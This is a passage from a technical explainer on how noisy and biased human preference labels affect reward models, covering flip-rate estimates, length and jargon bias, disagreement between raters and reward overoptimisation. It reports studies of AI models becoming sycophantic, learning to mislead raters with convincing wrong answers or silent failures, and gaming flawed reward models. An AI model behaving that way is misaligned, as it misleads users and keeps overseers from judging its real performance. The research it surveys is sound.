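Nobody observes the flip rate directly. Developers can measure how often two raters agree, and under uniform flipping one follows from the other. If every pair has a right answer and two raters err independently at the same rate e, they agree when both are right or both are wrong. Their rate of agreement is a = (1 − e)² + e², which rearranges to

(1 − 2e)² = 2a − 1

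The number of labels needed is inversely proportional to the left-hand side, so errors multiply it by 1/(2a − 1). OpenAI's raters for InstructGPT agreed 72.6% of the time, which would mean a flip rate of 16% and 2.2 times as many labels. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites a lower figure for Anthropic, whose researchers agreed with its crowd workers about 63% of the time. If both groups erred equally often, the flip rate would be 25% and the multiple 3.8. If the researchers were always right, the crowd workers would have erred 37% of the time, and the multiple would be 15.

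These estimates are crude. Much of the disagreement comes from pairs without a clear winner, where neither rater has made a mistake, so counting it as error makes the estimate of e too high. Mistakes that raters share make it too low, because they raise agreement without improving accuracy.

Another way to look for errors is to compare the labels with the judgments of other reward models. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) did this for Anthropic-HH, a widely used public dataset of human comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, using eight reward models with high RewardBench scores. None of the eight agreed with the human label on 7% of the comparisons, only one to three agreed on another 19%, and all eight agreed on 37%. At most three models agreed with the label on 39% of the harmlessness comparisons, compared with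 21% of the helpfulness comparisons.

Some of these labels are plainly wrong. In one pair, the user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas. One assistant suggested a bed and toys, the other advised talking to the dog to find out what it needed, and the second was labelled the better answer. Yeh and colleagues had three people re-examine 160 pairs, and these annotators could also call both answers good or both bad. Where the committee unanimously opposed the original label and most of the new annotators did too, the researchers attributed 64% of the cases to mislabelling. Other cases were matters of taste, such as whether an assistant should answer at once or ask a follow-up question. In many harmlessness pairs both answers were bad, so the original rater was forced to choose more or less at random.

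The committee's votes don't show that a quarter of the dataset is mislabelled. Its members were trained on other preference datasets, which also contain errors, and the researchers chose them for doing well on the same benchmark. If all eight favour a certain style, eight matching votes are little better evidence than one. The committee also cannot mark a pair as a tie. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that its votes may not match what people prefer.

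The same doubt applies to using the models' agreement to clean the data. The team reversed the labels that all eight models opposed, removed the harmlessness pairs with low agreement and left the rest unchanged. On 100 test prompts, GPT-4o judged a model trained on the cleaned data at least as good as one trained on the original data in 77% of cases. Accuracy at predicting preferences rose from 72% to 83%, but each model had its own test set, and the cleaned set no longer contained many of the difficult labels. Part of the improvement may therefore reflect agreement among AI systems.

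Wang and colleagues also arrived at about a quarter. They trained ten reward models on that dataset, averaged their scores, and found that the rejected answer scored higher in roughly 25% of the pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the human label in 96% of the 500 validation pairs where the reward models supported the label most strongly, and in 16% of the 500 where they supported it least. A reward model trained only on the least-supported fifth of the training data did worse on the validation set than the 50% that truly random labels would have given. But the researchers had selected that fifth because its labels contradicted the general pattern, so the result doesn't show whether those labels were slips or reflected a consistent minority taste.

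### One label on each pair, or three

A developer could have several people judge each pair and keep only the labels on which they agree. Under the flipping formula, this seems a poor use of money. At e = 0.2, the majority of three raters is wrong 10.4% of the time, so a pair labelled this way is worth 0.63 of a clean pair, by the factor (1 − 2e)². If the same three judgements are spread over three pairs, each pair is worth 0.36 of a clean pair, for a total of 1.08.

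In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of handling annotator disagreement when training reward models at Meta. Three annotators judged which of two replies was more engaging in chats between users and AI characters. The team trained reward models on only the pairs with unanimous labels, on all labels including conflicting ones, or on one random label per pair. On test pairs where all three annotators agreed, the untrained baseline was right 66.8% of the time. Training on unanimous labels raised this to 70.9%, on all labels to 70.6%, and on random single labels to 71.0%. A second type of reward model, which reads both replies together, improved from 67.1% to between 72.1% and 72.9%, with unanimous labels slightly ahead.

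However, single labels were nearly useless for testing. On a test set with one random label per pair, the baseline scored 59.0% and the trained models of the first type scored between 58.9% and 60.2%. The flipping formula explains much of this, because errors in test labels pull measured accuracy towards 50%, as they do a preference. The baseline's fall from 66.8% to 59.0% would correspond to a flip rate of 23%, which would cut a gain of four points to about two. Pairs with no clear winner, which the unanimous set leaves out, probably reduce the measured gain further.

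A developer can therefore buy one label per training item and save repeated judgements for a smaller test set. Nie and colleagues limit the finding to engagement, which is a matter of taste, and warn that tasks requiring factual precision may need stricter agreement among raters. Even when raters all agree, they can be wrong about a fact.

### Training methods that allow for noise

If a developer knows the flip rate, the loss itself can compensate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the correction of Chowdhury and colleagues as

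corrected loss = [(1 − e) · loss(label as given) − e · loss(label reversed)] / (1 − 2e)

When the corrected loss is averaged over the possible flips, the terms for the wrong label cancel and the clean loss remains. At e = 0.2, the loss for each label as given has a weight of 1.33 and the loss for the reversed label has a weight of −0.33. At e = 0.4, the weights are 3 and −2. The correction returns the shrunken score gaps to their proper size, but it cannot restore the missing information, and the large opposing weights make training more sensitive to chance. It also needs the right value of e, and sources differ on what that is. The guide puts most real noise between 5% and 20%, while *Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates of 20% to 40% for public datasets.

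Label smoothing works in the opposite direction, by replacing a label of 100% for the chosen answer with, say, 90%, so that widening a gap beyond 2.2 no longer lowers the loss. On average this has the same effect as flipping another 10% of the labels, and the gaps shrink further. The benefit is that the network is less likely to memorise individual mistakes when it sees the same data repeatedly. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, argue that smoothing all preference labels by the same amount works badly. They smooth each label according to how strongly a group of reward models favours the chosen answer, and the label switches to the other answer if the models favour that one strongly enough.

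Zhang and colleagues instead trained two reward models side by side. From every batch, each model picks the pairs on which its scores most clearly support the human label, and the other model trains on those pairs. The share kept is one minus the estimated flip rate. This exchange makes the models less likely to reinforce their own mistakes, as a model that filtered its own data would tend to do. Both models also train on the easiest pairs first. The table shows the average accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, in per cent, after the team flipped labels at random.

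| Method | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard loss | 72.4 | 67.8 | 63.4 |
| Label smoothing | 72.6 | 69.9 | 61.9 |
| Loss correction | 74.1 | 70.0 | 62.3 |
| Two models filtering each other's data | 76.9 | 74.2 | 68.2 |

Smoothing and correction help by about two points at 20% noise but do worse than the standard loss at 40%. Filtering is ahead at every noise level, by 4.8 points at 40%. The largest gain at 40% noise was 9.9 points on RewardBench, from 64.4% to 74.4%, for models trained on Anthropic's comparisons. The same models gained only 1.1 points on held-out comparisons from Anthropic's dataset, perhaps because errors in those test labels hid the improvement. Filtering also discards pairs that are hard to learn, including correct labels on difficult questions, and keeps mistakes that follow an easy pattern. Average accuracy does not capture this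 drawback.

Other methods estimate the reliability of each comparison. Bukharin and colleagues add an adjustable correction to every score gap and penalise its size. This limits each label's influence on the network, so a label that flatly contradicts the scores counts no more than one on a pair with nearly equal scores. The method beat the standard loss in 26 of their 27 robot experiments. On the hardest HalfCheetah setting it raised the return from 9% to 21%, still a poor result. Their proof that the method recovers the true reward requires the share of wrong labels to shrink towards zero as the dataset grows. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) objects that real datasets have a fixed share of wrong labels, and gives each comparison a weight between 0 for a reversed label and 1 for a correct one, with ½ for a tie. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) describes using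 features of the pair to estimate the chance that its label is flipped. One such feature is the length of the answers, since long answers are more tiring to judge.

Raters also differ in reliability. A label from someone who errs 10% of the time is worth 16 labels from someone who errs 40% of the time, again by the factor (1 − 2e)². Developers can estimate these error rates without an answer key if three raters judge the same pairs. For raters 1 and 2, twice their rate of agreement minus one equals (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂). The other two pairings give similar equations, and together the three equations determine all three error rates. For example, if raters 1 and 2 agree 74% of the time, raters 1 and 3 agree 66%, and raters 2 and 3 agree 62%, their error rates are 10%, 20% and 30%. The calculation assumes that the raters err independently. If two of them habitually choose the longer answer, they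 will agree more often, and the equations will underestimate both their error rates.

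## Systematic errors in human judgement

Suppose a short answer is truly better than a long one by 0.5 points on the Bradley–Terry scale, but raters give the long one 0.8 extra points for its length. The long answer then looks better to them by 0.3 points, and they choose it 57% of the time. Collecting more judgements makes the wrong result more certain. The majority favours the short answer 36% of the time with five raters, about 7% with 101, and about one time in a million with 1,001. With infinite data, the reward model puts the long answer ahead by exactly 0.3. If both answers are equally likely under the reference policy and β = 0.1, the optimal policy for the true reward gives the short answer 148 times as often as the long one, but the optimal policy for the learned reward gives the long one 20 times as often as the short one.

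Unlike random flips, a consistent bias can reverse the ranking of two answers, but only when it is larger than the true difference in quality. If raters overrate the long answer by 0.8 points, a short answer that is better by 2 points still leads by 1.2. Systematic errors therefore change the ranking mostly among answers of similar quality, which become more common as the policy improves.

Researchers can't detect this error from the labels either. The labels show only that the longer answer leads by 0.3 points, which could happen because raters overvalue length by 0.8 points or because they really do want the longer answer. Correcting the error requires information from outside the comparisons, such as an experiment, an expert or an assumption about how people err. Errors of this kind already do measurable harm in ordinary assistants, and some writers on AI risk argue that they would be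 fatal in a powerful enough system.

### Length, formatting and confidence

Long, well-organised answers are often better than short ones, so a rater in a hurry can use length and layout as signs of quality. Confidence may work the same way. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) hypothesises that people more readily believe a claim stated as plain fact, and that complex language makes the writer seem knowledgeable. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a policy can also add such features more easily than it can improve its reasoning.

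*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of each feature separately, using pairs of answers that differed mainly in length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness or flattery. A language model rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so that both answers in the pair had been rewritten by the model. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Four reward models, all trained on one public collection of comparisons, scored the same pairs and disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time on average. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed more than half the time.

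The training data partly explain this. When only one of two answers contained jargon, the original labels favoured it 54.4% of the time, perhaps because experts use jargon and also tend to be right. The reward models turned this slight tilt into a strong preference that people did not share when they saw jargon in isolation. For lists, the reward models matched human taste quite closely. They favoured the structured answer 89.5% of the time, about as often as people who judged the isolated pairs, although the original labels favoured it only 65.5% of the time. Whether that taste is an error depends on what the developer wants.

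Bharadwaj and colleagues then added new training pairs. They took comparisons in which neither answer had the unwanted feature, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, and kept the original choice as the label. This gave the reward model many examples in which the answer with jargon or padding was the rejected one. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 points for jargon, but only 3.4 points for length. For lists and flattery, which the models had not favoured more than people did, the extra data raised disagreement by about four or five points.

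A simpler remedy is to subtract a penalty for length from the reward. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Bias Substitution* by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a penalty of λ points per 100 tokens. As they raised λ from 0 to 8, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Training without the penalty did not change confidence or accuracy, so the penalty was responsible. The researchers attribute this to the penalty discouraging hedging. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change, so a developer who checked only that would have missed the damage. The experiment used one small policy and one reward model, with four runs per setting.

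Lamparth and colleagues also proved that no score on a fixed set of test answers can show that such a correction worked. The same reward model, with the same score, can produce a better policy, a worse one or one with a different bias, depending on the reference policy from which training starts. They recommend optimising a policy against the corrected reward model and then measuring the length, confidence and sycophancy of its answers as well as their correctness. None of the 30 published remedies they surveyed came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere.

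Before correcting for length, a developer has to know how much of raters' preference for longer answers is a mistake. *JudgmentBench* (2026), which covers legal work, tested this by regenerating the lower-quality answer in 300 pairs to reverse which answer was longer, then having returning raters judge the pairs again. In the example of the short and long answers, raters would choose the better one 43% of the time when it was shorter and 79% of the time when it was longer. These shares correspond to score gaps of −0.3 and 1.3. The average gap, 0.5, is the true difference in quality, and half the difference between the two gaps, 0.8, is the bonus for length. The calculation assumes that extra length helps both answers equally and that rewriting changes nothing else that matters. The second assumption is doubtful in law, where the extra length may cover edge cases that a good lawyer would mention.

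### Agreement with the rater's own views

People tend to like answers that confirm their beliefs. A reward model trained on their choices can learn to reward agreement, and a policy trained on its scores may become sycophantic, affirming users' views at the expense of the truth. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this preference in the helpfulness comparisons of Anthropic-HH, a dataset in which the person who wrote the prompt also chose between the answers.

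GPT-4 labelled 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these features predicted the human choice correctly for 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, and truthful answers also had an advantage. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

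Optimising against the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 had mixed effects on sycophancy. When the reward model picked the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers were less likely than the policy's ordinary answers to follow users' wrong guesses or repeat their mistakes. During reinforcement learning, however, the assistant repeated users' mistakes more often and gave warmer feedback on texts that users said they liked. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began. Adding a request for truthful answers to the start of each dialogue that the reward model scored made it consistently pick less sycophantic answers, so it could recognise truthful answers better than its ordinary scores suggested.

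*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives a more exact account of how raters' preferences can make a model sycophantic. Shapira et al. consider prompts that contain a false belief, and pairs of answers in which one endorses the belief and the other corrects it. They calculate the log odds that raters choose the endorsement in each pair, then average these over all pairs. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters correctly, then with unlimited data the reward model scores endorsements higher than corrections on average exactly when this average is positive. When it does, light optimisation against the reward model makes the policy more sycophantic.

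A reward model can score corrections higher on average even when raters favour agreement in most judgements. For example, when comparing a response that endorses a false belief with one that corrects it, raters might choose the endorsement 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the belief is plainly dangerous. They then choose endorsement in 54% of all judgements, but the average log odds of choosing it are about −0.09, so corrections score slightly higher on average. Strong optimisation can still favour endorsement if a few endorsements have exceptionally high scores.

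To test the theory, Shapira and colleagues took many factual questions in which the user suggested something false, and generated 64 answers to each that endorsed the suggestion and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score on 30% to 40% of the questions. On those questions, best-of-n sampling produced sycophantic answers more often as n grew, and on the rest it produced them less often. The model that wrote the answers was instructed to agree or to correct, so the 30% to 40% figure may not hold for answers that a policy gives without such instructions.

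Their remedy subtracts a penalty from every answer that endorses a false belief:

penalty = β log(m₁/m₀), or zero if this is negative

Here m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) over the reference policy's endorsing answers, and m₀ is the same average over its correcting answers. If every endorsement scores 0.3 above every correction, the penalty is 0.3. Shapira and colleagues proved that, among all policies no more sycophantic than the reference policy, this penalty gives the one closest to the policy that ordinary training produces. They did not test the penalty, but they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling. The penalty needs a detector for endorsement, and a policy could learn to endorse beliefs through hints that the detector misses.

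Even a perfect penalty would only stop sycophancy from rising above the reference policy's level, which may already be high. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, used three tests to measure sycophancy after each training stage in three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Before preference training, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after it. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

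These results weaken the evidence that human raters cause sycophancy, but don't rule it out. The models were earlier trained to imitate text from larger AI systems, which had themselves been through preference training. In all three model families, the preferred answers in the comparison data also scored higher than the rejected ones on an internal measure of sycophancy. Other findings about the early stages of training conflict. Yang and colleagues found that models often gave up correct answers under pressure before they had any training as assistants. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, examined 13 checkpoints and found this behaviour largely absent at that stage but present in every later checkpoint. The amount of sycophancy due to preference training probably also varies between developers. In 2025, OpenAI attributed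 a sycophantic version of GPT-4o partly to putting too much weight on short-term user feedback.

Replacing human raters with AI judges may worsen the bias towards flattery. In the flattery pairs of Bharadwaj and colleagues, people chose the flattering answer about half the time, but three commercial language models chose it in roughly 75% to 85% of cases. A cheaper change is to have someone other than the prompt's author judge the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this would help, because a rater who shares the user's misconception will favour an answer that repeats it. But a separate rater with strong views on the subject would not be neutral either, and separate raters may still reward an answer for being supportive. For now, the agreement penalty has the best support, at least for questions with known answers.

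### Flaws the rater cannot see

A fair and careful rater may still lack the information needed to judge. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball. Raters watching a video sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when it was only in front of the ball. If a real grasp and an apparent one look identical, they get the same score however many labels the developer collects. The optimal policy then produces real and apparent grasps in the same proportions as the reference policy. If apparent grasps are ten times as common as real ones under the reference policy, they stay ten times as common.

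When raters can't see flaws, a policy can also have an incentive to hide them. If two programs both fail, one with an error message and one silently, a rater who sees only the output will prefer the silent one, and the reward model will learn to score the missing error message as an advantage. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) studied such effects in human raters who had limited time or expertise to judge answers to questions and programming tasks. After the models were trained on human feedback, their wrong answers were more convincing, and raters overestimated the models' performance.

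Sharma and colleagues tested how well a reward model favours true answers when the truth is hard to check. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as popular errors about health, and wrote prompts in which a user stated one and asked for comment. For each misconception, they sampled 4,096 sycophantic answers and kept the one that a reward model scored highest, to get a persuasive endorsement. The Claude 2 reward model scored these endorsements above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time.

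Crowd workers also favoured explained corrections overall, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These workers were not the users in the prompts and could not look anything up, so their mistakes probably came more from missing knowledge than from a wish to hear agreement. The researchers also sampled 4,096 answers to each of the hardest misconceptions from a policy instructed to be sycophantic, then selected the best one. About 75% of the selected answers were sycophantic when the Claude 2 reward model was the judge, compared with about 25% for a judge that always preferred the truth, so a better judge could have prevented most of the failures without any change to the policy.

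Raters also overlook flaws they could have found. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports an experiment in which people checked an AI system's suggestions. When they had to supply a correction for every suggestion they marked as wrong, they made fewer corrections and missed more errors. People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptics did, but sceptics changed more suggestions that were right. Bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference.

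The best remedy is to make the flaw visible, for example by adding a second camera to film the robot hand or a test suite to check the programs. Where no such tool exists, trained assistants and debate can help raters see the flaw. A developer can also restrict the comparisons to outputs that raters can judge and hope that the reward model generalises to harder ones. Raters should also report more mistakes if they can mark one without having to fix it, and allowing this requires no extra work.

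### Disagreement between people

Pooling comparisons from different raters can produce a misleading reward model even if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B by 2 points, while the other 40% prefer B by 10 points, perhaps because A mocks their religion. If each rater follows the Bradley–Terry model, the larger group chooses A 88% of the time and the smaller group almost never does. A is then chosen in 52.8% of all judgements, and the reward model scores it about 0.1 points above B, even though B is better by 2.8 points when averaged over all raters.

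A stronger preference makes a person choose more consistently, but consistency cannot exceed 100%, so the labels would hardly change if A were 100 points worse for the smaller group instead of 10. Some people would object to the average itself, since it assumes that one person's points are comparable with another's. But a developer who cares how badly an answer affects a minority cannot learn this from the pooled labels.

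*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) showed that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons behaves like a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks each answer by the average share of comparisons it wins against all the alternatives. The paper uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the raters' choices but is missing from the model's input, such as differences between raters.

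Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, the other 40% rank them B, C, A, and the raters make no errors. If the data compare only A and B, A ranks first with 60% of the wins. If C is added and every pair appears equally often, A wins 60% of its comparisons against each rival, for an average of 60%. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, for an average of 70%, so the reward model now ranks B first, even though no rater has changed their mind about A and B. The order depends on which other answers the developer includes, and few developers choose those answers with voting rules in mind.

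The hidden disagreement can be detected in the same example. Raters always prefer B to C, so the scores of B and C must be far apart, but raters split 60 to 40 when they compare A with either one, and no single score for A can fit both results. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore train the reward model to predict a range of possible scores for each answer. A would have a wide range, above B for some raters and below C for others, while B and C would have narrow ones. A wide range is a sign that an average may hide a conflict. The developer can then choose answers by the lower end of their ranges, so that an answer some people find terrible isn't chosen because others love it.

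When raters can only choose A or B, a population split into a 60% group that prefers A and a 40% group that prefers B produces the same labels as one in which everyone is 60% inclined towards A. Recording which rater gave each label would help distinguish these cases, if each rater judges enough pairs. The developer would still have to decide how much weight each group deserves.

### Modelling when a rater is likely to be wrong

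A developer can model the rater's errors when training the reward model instead of improving the labels. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* proposes adjusting the Bradley–Terry formula to account for how well a rater's choices are likely to match their real values. In a setting where raters were likely to be unreliable, reward models trained this way gave more weight to features such as factual accuracy than models trained with existing methods did.

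A simple version multiplies the score gap by a reliability factor w between 0 and 1. This works like the division by τ for errors on close pairs, except that w varies with the question. The label has no influence when w = 0 and its usual effect when w = 1. A developer might set w near 1 for questions about everyday facts and near 0 for questions about tax law. The reward model then learns that accuracy matters from pairs in which raters can recognise it, and generalises this to other questions. But w only describes how noisy a judgement is, so if raters favour long answers on the easy questions too, the reward model will learn that preference from them.

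Lang and Forré model what raters believe they are seeing. In their framework a person judges behaviour by its features, and two sums describe the process:

true value = sum over features of (how far the feature is present) × (how much the rater values it)

judged value = sum over features of (how far the rater believes it is present) × (how much the rater values it)

A rater might give 5 points to a hand that only appears to grasp a ball. If the developer knows that the rater believed the ball was in the hand, the developer can infer that a real grasp is worth 5 points and the apparent one is worth 0. An ordinary reward model would give the apparent grasp 5 points.

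This works only if raters' beliefs vary enough. Suppose raters always assume that a ball in the hand is also held securely. A score of five points could then mean 5 for the grasp and 0 for security, or 2 and 3, so the value of a loose grasp remains unknown. Lang and Forré proved that the ambiguity disappears when the linear span of the feature combinations that raters believe occur includes every combination that can actually occur.

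The theory makes strong assumptions. The developer must know which features matter to the rater, how far each is present in the actual behaviour, and what the rater believes about it. Raters must also be able to state the judged value exactly. Knowing the actual behaviour is the hardest requirement, since it takes an observer who sees more than the rater does. Lang and Forré show that a less exact model is enough if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true one allows. They suggest building it from the internal representations of large AI models, but have not tested this in an experiment.

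Correcting labels with a wrong description of the rater can also introduce errors. Suppose the raters who put the long answer ahead by 0.3 overvalue length by 0.2, so that the long answer is truly better by 0.1. A developer who assumes they overvalue it by 0.8 and subtracts that amount will put the short answer ahead by 0.5, although the uncorrected labels had the order right. Developers can find the right figure from a small set of careful expert judgements, as long as the experts don't share the raters' bias and the bias is the same on the outputs that the reward model will score.

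## What happens when a policy is optimised against a flawed reward model

A reward model can mislead a policy even if its errors average zero. When each answer's proxy reward is its gold reward plus such an error, the answer with the highest proxy reward is usually good, but it usually also has a large positive error, because both raise the proxy reward. Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning both search for high proxy reward, so they select for positive errors as well as quality.

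Suppose that gold rewards and errors are independent and that both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The best of 16 answers then has an average proxy reward of 2.5, of which 1.25 is gold reward and 1.25 is error. A perfect reward model would have found an answer with a gold reward of 1.77 on average. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, proved the general rule for independent normal variables. With both rewards measured from their averages,

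expected gold reward = proxy reward × Var(gold) / [Var(gold) + Var(error)]

If the errors and the gold rewards have equal variances, half of the gain in proxy reward is a gain in gold reward. If the errors have twice the standard deviation of the gold rewards, only a fifth is. More selection still never does harm in this model, because the expected gold reward always rises with the proxy reward. Quality can fall only if the errors have a different distribution or depend on the quality of the answer.

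### When very large errors are not rare enough

Normally distributed errors are harmless at very high proxy rewards because huge errors almost never happen. An answer can reach a proxy reward of 10 with a gold reward of 5 and an error of 5, or with an average gold reward and an error of 10. Under the normal distributions above, the first combination is about 70 billion times as likely, so answers with very high proxy rewards are also very good answers.

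Now let the chance of an error above x be 1/x³, for x above 1. An error above 10 occurs once in 1,000 answers, while a gold reward above 5 together with an error above 5 occurs about once in 440 million. Almost all very high scores are now due to the error alone. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed because the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied answers that score above a threshold. They proved that as the threshold rises, the answers' expected gold reward falls back to that of an answer picked without any selection if the reward model's errors are independent of quality and have a much heavier tail than the gold reward. If the errors' tail is light enough and gold reward has no upper limit, the expected gold reward grows without limit. The title refers to Goodhart's law,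 the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

A KL penalty does not solve the problem, because it depends on how often a policy changes its behaviour and hardly at all on how extreme the rare changes are. With the 1/x³ errors, one answer in a billion from the reference policy has an error above 1,000, and the average error of such answers is 1,500. A policy that gives them 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the reference policy gains 15 points of average proxy reward, with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. A policy that gives answers with errors above a million once in 100,000 times also gains 15 points, with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats. With even larger and rarer errors, a policy can get arbitrarily high proxy reward while its KL divergence stays arbitrarily close to zero.

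A divergence this small leaves almost no room for real improvement. If the gold reward is normally distributed, a divergence of K nats can raise its average by at most √(2K) standard deviations, which is about 0.02 standard deviations for 0.0003 nats. The penalised objective has no maximum in this situation, whatever the value of β. It is less certain where training would end up. Kwa and colleagues point out that these policies are one family among many with high proxy reward, and that the outcome depends on how training proceeds.

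Best-of-n sampling is less prone to runaway proxy reward, since it makes no answer more than n times as likely. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) covers rewards whose tails fall at least as fast as e^(−x^θ), which count as heavy when θ is below 1. For these rewards, the proxy reward of best-of-n grows no faster than about (log n)^(1/θ), so it cannot grow without limit while the policy's divergence from the original stays near zero. The bound does not guarantee that the selected answers are good, and it excludes power-law tails such as 1/x³.

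Real reward models don't seem to have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two open ones, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, by scoring random strings of tokens and texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores were close to normally distributed, except that the larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous. The best string found in a direct search for extreme scores got 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's own texts. But it was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would require 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. A stronger search might find more extreme strings, and other reward models may behave differently. Still, heavy tails are a poor explanation for the overoptimisation that researchers observe.

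### Errors that depend on quality

Kwa and colleagues think the more likely cause of failure is a link between the size of the errors and the quality of the answers. In their example, errors average zero at every level of quality and have light tails, but selection still fails. Gold reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores every answer correctly, except those within one standard deviation of average, where its errors have a standard deviation of 2. An excellent answer is scored correctly, so it needs a gold reward of 10 to score 10, while a mediocre answer needs an error of between 9 and 11, which is far more likely. Selecting only the highest-scoring answers therefore returns mediocre ones.

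*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) works out a similar case for questions with right and wrong answers. Suppose the reward model's scores for right answers have mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, those for wrong answers have μ_w and σ_w, and all are normal. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers are more spread out, accuracy rises with n at first and later falls. The top wrong answer catches up with the top right one at roughly

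n* = exp[ (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ]

Suppose right answers score one point higher on average than wrong ones, and the scores of right answers have a standard deviation of 1. If the scores of wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.25, the formula gives a best n of about 3,000 samples. If it is 1.5, the best n is about 7. The formula is only a first approximation, but it explains why a reward model that works well with four candidates may be useless with a hundred. The average scores for right and wrong answers, which a developer is likely to check, are the same for both standard deviations.

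Wrong answers may well be more spread out in practice, because there are more ways to be wrong and some wrong answers resemble nothing in the training data.

### The gold-model experiments

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI were the first to measure overoptimisation systematically. Using human raters would have taken a huge number of judgements, since the differences are small and had to be measured at many points in each run. The team instead used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, and treated its scores as the "gold" reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher, and the team trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling or PPO, and tracked the policy's gold reward.

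None of the labels was wrong by the standard of the gold reward. The flaws in the proxies came only from limited data, smaller networks and the chances of training. Even so, the gold reward first rose and then fell while the proxy reward continued to climb. With d for the square root of the KL divergence and R for the gain in gold reward over the reference policy, two simple curves fitted the results:

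best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The square root is a natural scale, because moving the average of a normal distribution by δ standard deviations costs δ²/2 nats, so d is proportional to the size of the move. The coefficient α sets how fast the gold reward rises, and β how quickly the errors eat into the gain. (The curve for reinforcement learning cannot be right for very small d, where its slope becomes infinite.)

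With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain from best-of-n sampling is 0.75 at d = 1, peaks at 1 when d = 2, and returns to zero at d = 4, after which the policy is worse than the one it started from. In general the peak is at d = α/(2β), which here corresponds to 4 nats, or the best of about 148 answers. Halving β moves the peak to d = 4, or 16 nats, and doubles its height. With the original coefficients, the curve for reinforcement learning would peak at d = 20, or about 400 nats. This is not a forecast, because the fitted coefficients differ between the methods, but the logarithm in the reinforcement learning curve does make it bend much later.

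The team chose the formula for the best-of-n curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples (about 6 nats). The formula then correctly predicted the results of a new experiment with up to 60,000 samples (about 10 nats), which is better evidence for it than how well it fit the original data.

The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and the results for a single prompt can be erratic. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a proxy with 12 million parameters chose "A sponge" as the best of 10 answers. With 30 samples it chose a remark about stirring liquids, and with 100 a description of a tornado. From 10 to 100 samples, the proxy reward rose from 0.23 to 0.90 and the gold reward fell from 0.48 to −0.34. But with 30,000 samples it chose a definition of a pothole, which had a gold reward of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The pothole's score also shows that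 the gold model is not always right.

#### Size of the reward model, the data and the policy

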